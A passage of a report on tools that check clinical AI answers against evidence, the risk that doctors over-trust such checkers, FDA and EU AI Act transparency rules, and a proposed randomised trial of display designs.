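Clinicians agreed much less often on the statements a checker is meant to find. Agreement was only 31% to 34% on statements that at least one clinician marked "not supported". Some drop is inevitable, because this group excludes every statement that all three clinicians approved. Still, the low agreement suggests that separate labels for unsupported and contradicted claims will be hard to apply consistently, even if they are useful to the doctor.

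VeriFact's agreement with the consensus was about 79% on human-written summaries, even after Chung and colleagues merged the two unfavourable labels. One reason it wasn't higher is that the doctors who wrote the summaries knew things that weren't in the available notes. VeriFact may therefore wrongly flag observations that a doctor adds to an AI draft. It also can't detect omissions, and it treats the patient's record as true, including old mistakes that staff have copied from one note to the next. According to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, NEJM AI published the study in December 2025, and the researchers see VeriFact as a check on AI-drafted documents before they enter the record.

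*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks answers drawn from medical literature in two ways. Small language models assess whether the retrieved passages support a claim, and the claim is also checked against a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked medical facts. The second check helps when the passages leave something out. The language models gave a support score of 0.93 to the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, because none of the passages mentioned Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous complication. Adding the knowledge graph reduced the score to 0.18.

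MedRAGChecker's language models were 87.4% accurate, but Ji and colleagues measured this against GPT-4.1's verdicts rather than clinicians'. The models did best on claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted. On contradicted claims, their F1 score was only 41 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of contradictions found with the share of alarms that were right, so a checker that scored 41% on both would have an F1 of 41.)

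Ji and colleagues also had people judge claims on which the full system and its text-only version gave different verdicts. They report that the judges agreed with the full system 69.8% of the time and with the text-only version 63.4% of the time. These figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100% and a judge can't agree with two different verdicts on the same claim. The researchers recommend the tool as a screening aid with human oversight, and these results don't justify more than that.

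CrossCover is a commercial product from MDCalc, known for its online medical calculators. Yesil (2026), in *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI*, describes it as a layer between the doctor and a clinical chatbot. It removes identifying patient details from outgoing questions, then compares the chatbot's answers with established medical evidence. MDCalc argues on its blog that cross-checking is needed because a language model sounds the same whether it is right or wrong. That is a good reason to want a checker, but a hospital also needs to know how many errors CrossCover misses, and Yesil gives no error rate.

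Doximity, another clinical AI company, reports that its dose-checking tool outperformed general-purpose AI models (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). The company did the research itself, so an outside test would be more convincing.

The main danger with all of these tools is that doctors will trust the checker instead of checking the claims themselves. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 claims are wrong and the checker catches half of them, roughly as the fact-checking software did on new questions in Vladika and colleagues' study. Suppose also that a specialist catches 47.8% of errors, the average rate for the errors planted in discharge summaries.

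| Who checks | Wrong claims that get through |
|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 26 |
| Checker alone | 25 |
| Checker, then specialist | 13 |

The checker halves the number of missed errors only if the specialist keeps reading as carefully as before. If she stops reading because the software has approved the claims, patients are hardly any safer than without it. The figure of 13 is also optimistic, because it assumes that the errors the software misses are no harder for a person to spot than the ones it catches.

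An interface could reduce this risk by marking only problems and leaving out the green ticks. The doctor would still see the passage beside each claim, but she would see no sign that someone else had already done the checking. This is an argument rather than a finding, but a trial could easily test it by showing the ticks to only half of the participants.

### What the law requires

American law gives developers a reason to make advice checkable. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates decision support software as a device if it fails the test of independent review. Under this test, set by the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016, the maker must intend the software to let a professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy).

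The FDA's current guidance, dated January 29, 2026, replaced a version issued on January 6. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. National Law Review adds that the software should present relevant information about the patient and other knowns and unknowns. This supports marking which patient facts are missing.

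A maker could put much of this in a manual that doctors do not open while treating patients. The statutory test concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, and its wording does not require evidence that doctors catch errors.

The FDA treats urgent decisions differently. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency thinks software meant to support time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. It hasn't settled which decisions count as time-critical. Software for the woman with a pulse of 194 might well be a device, even if it showed a passage beside every claim. That seems reasonable, because evidence is of little use to a doctor who has no time to read it.

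The European Union's AI Act has two kinds of transparency rule. One, in Article 50, requires disclosure when people are interacting with an AI, and has applied since August 2, 2026 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and the new transparency rules that day (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Such disclosure does little for a doctor who already knows she is using a chatbot.

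The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant to checking. Makers must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness of this bias may not protect patients much, since flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

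These duties don't apply yet. Mills reports that a 2026 amendment left the human oversight duties unchanged but moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, with a further deadline in August 2028. The later date probably applies to most decision support that counts as a medical device, because the Act regulates devices through EU product law rather than its list of stand-alone uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

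### A trial that would test the design

Neither set of rules specifies which display helps a hospital's doctors catch errors. Researchers could test this by giving every clinician the same recommendations and randomly assigning each clinician to one display: the recommendation alone, a written explanation, citations the clinician can open, or claims with the source passages beside them. Participants should be clinicians who make that kind of decision in their own work, and the researchers should have no stake in any of the displays.

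Each clinician would see 20 cases, four of them with a planted error. Each error should test a different weakness:

- **A contradicted claim:** the answer recommends six months of a drug, but the guideline passage recommends a year.
- **A partly supported claim:** the passage matches the drug and the dose but doesn't mention the starting date.
- **A missing patient fact:** the answer ignores asthma that is in the notes.
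- **A wrong conclusion from true claims:** the answer blames a new drug for an injury that began before the first dose.

Showing passages beside the claims should help clinicians most in catching the contradicted claim. If clinicians also became more willing to accept the other three errors, the display would be falsely reassuring them. The researchers should tell participants that some advice may be wrong, but not how much, since any responsible hospital would also warn its clinicians about possible errors.

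The main outcome should be the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians accept, reported alongside the share of right ones they reject. Suppose they accept 50% of wrong recommendations with a written explanation and 35% with passages beside the claims. If every decision were independent, each group would need about 166 decisions on wrong advice for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike, and a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the number to about 266. With four wrong recommendations per clinician, that means 67 clinicians in each group, or 268 in total. The oncology trial recruited 356, so a trial of this size is feasible, but it would be too small to compare the displays on each type of error.

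Clinicians should rate their trust in each recommendation, and the researchers should average the ratings separately for right and wrong advice. The researchers should then compare the gap between the two averages across displays, because a display that merely reassures clinicians would not change that gap.

The software should log every source a clinician opens, how long it stays open, and whether they open it before or after the decision. Clicks alone wouldn't show whether clinicians use the display with passages, since there is nothing to open. Eye-tracking in a smaller group would show whether they read those passages.

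The researchers should record the total time per case and let clinicians skip the checking, because a display that works only when people have to use it may fail in a busy clinic. They should also continue the trial for several weeks with a much lower rate of AI errors, to see whether clinicians still read the passages after a long run of good advice.
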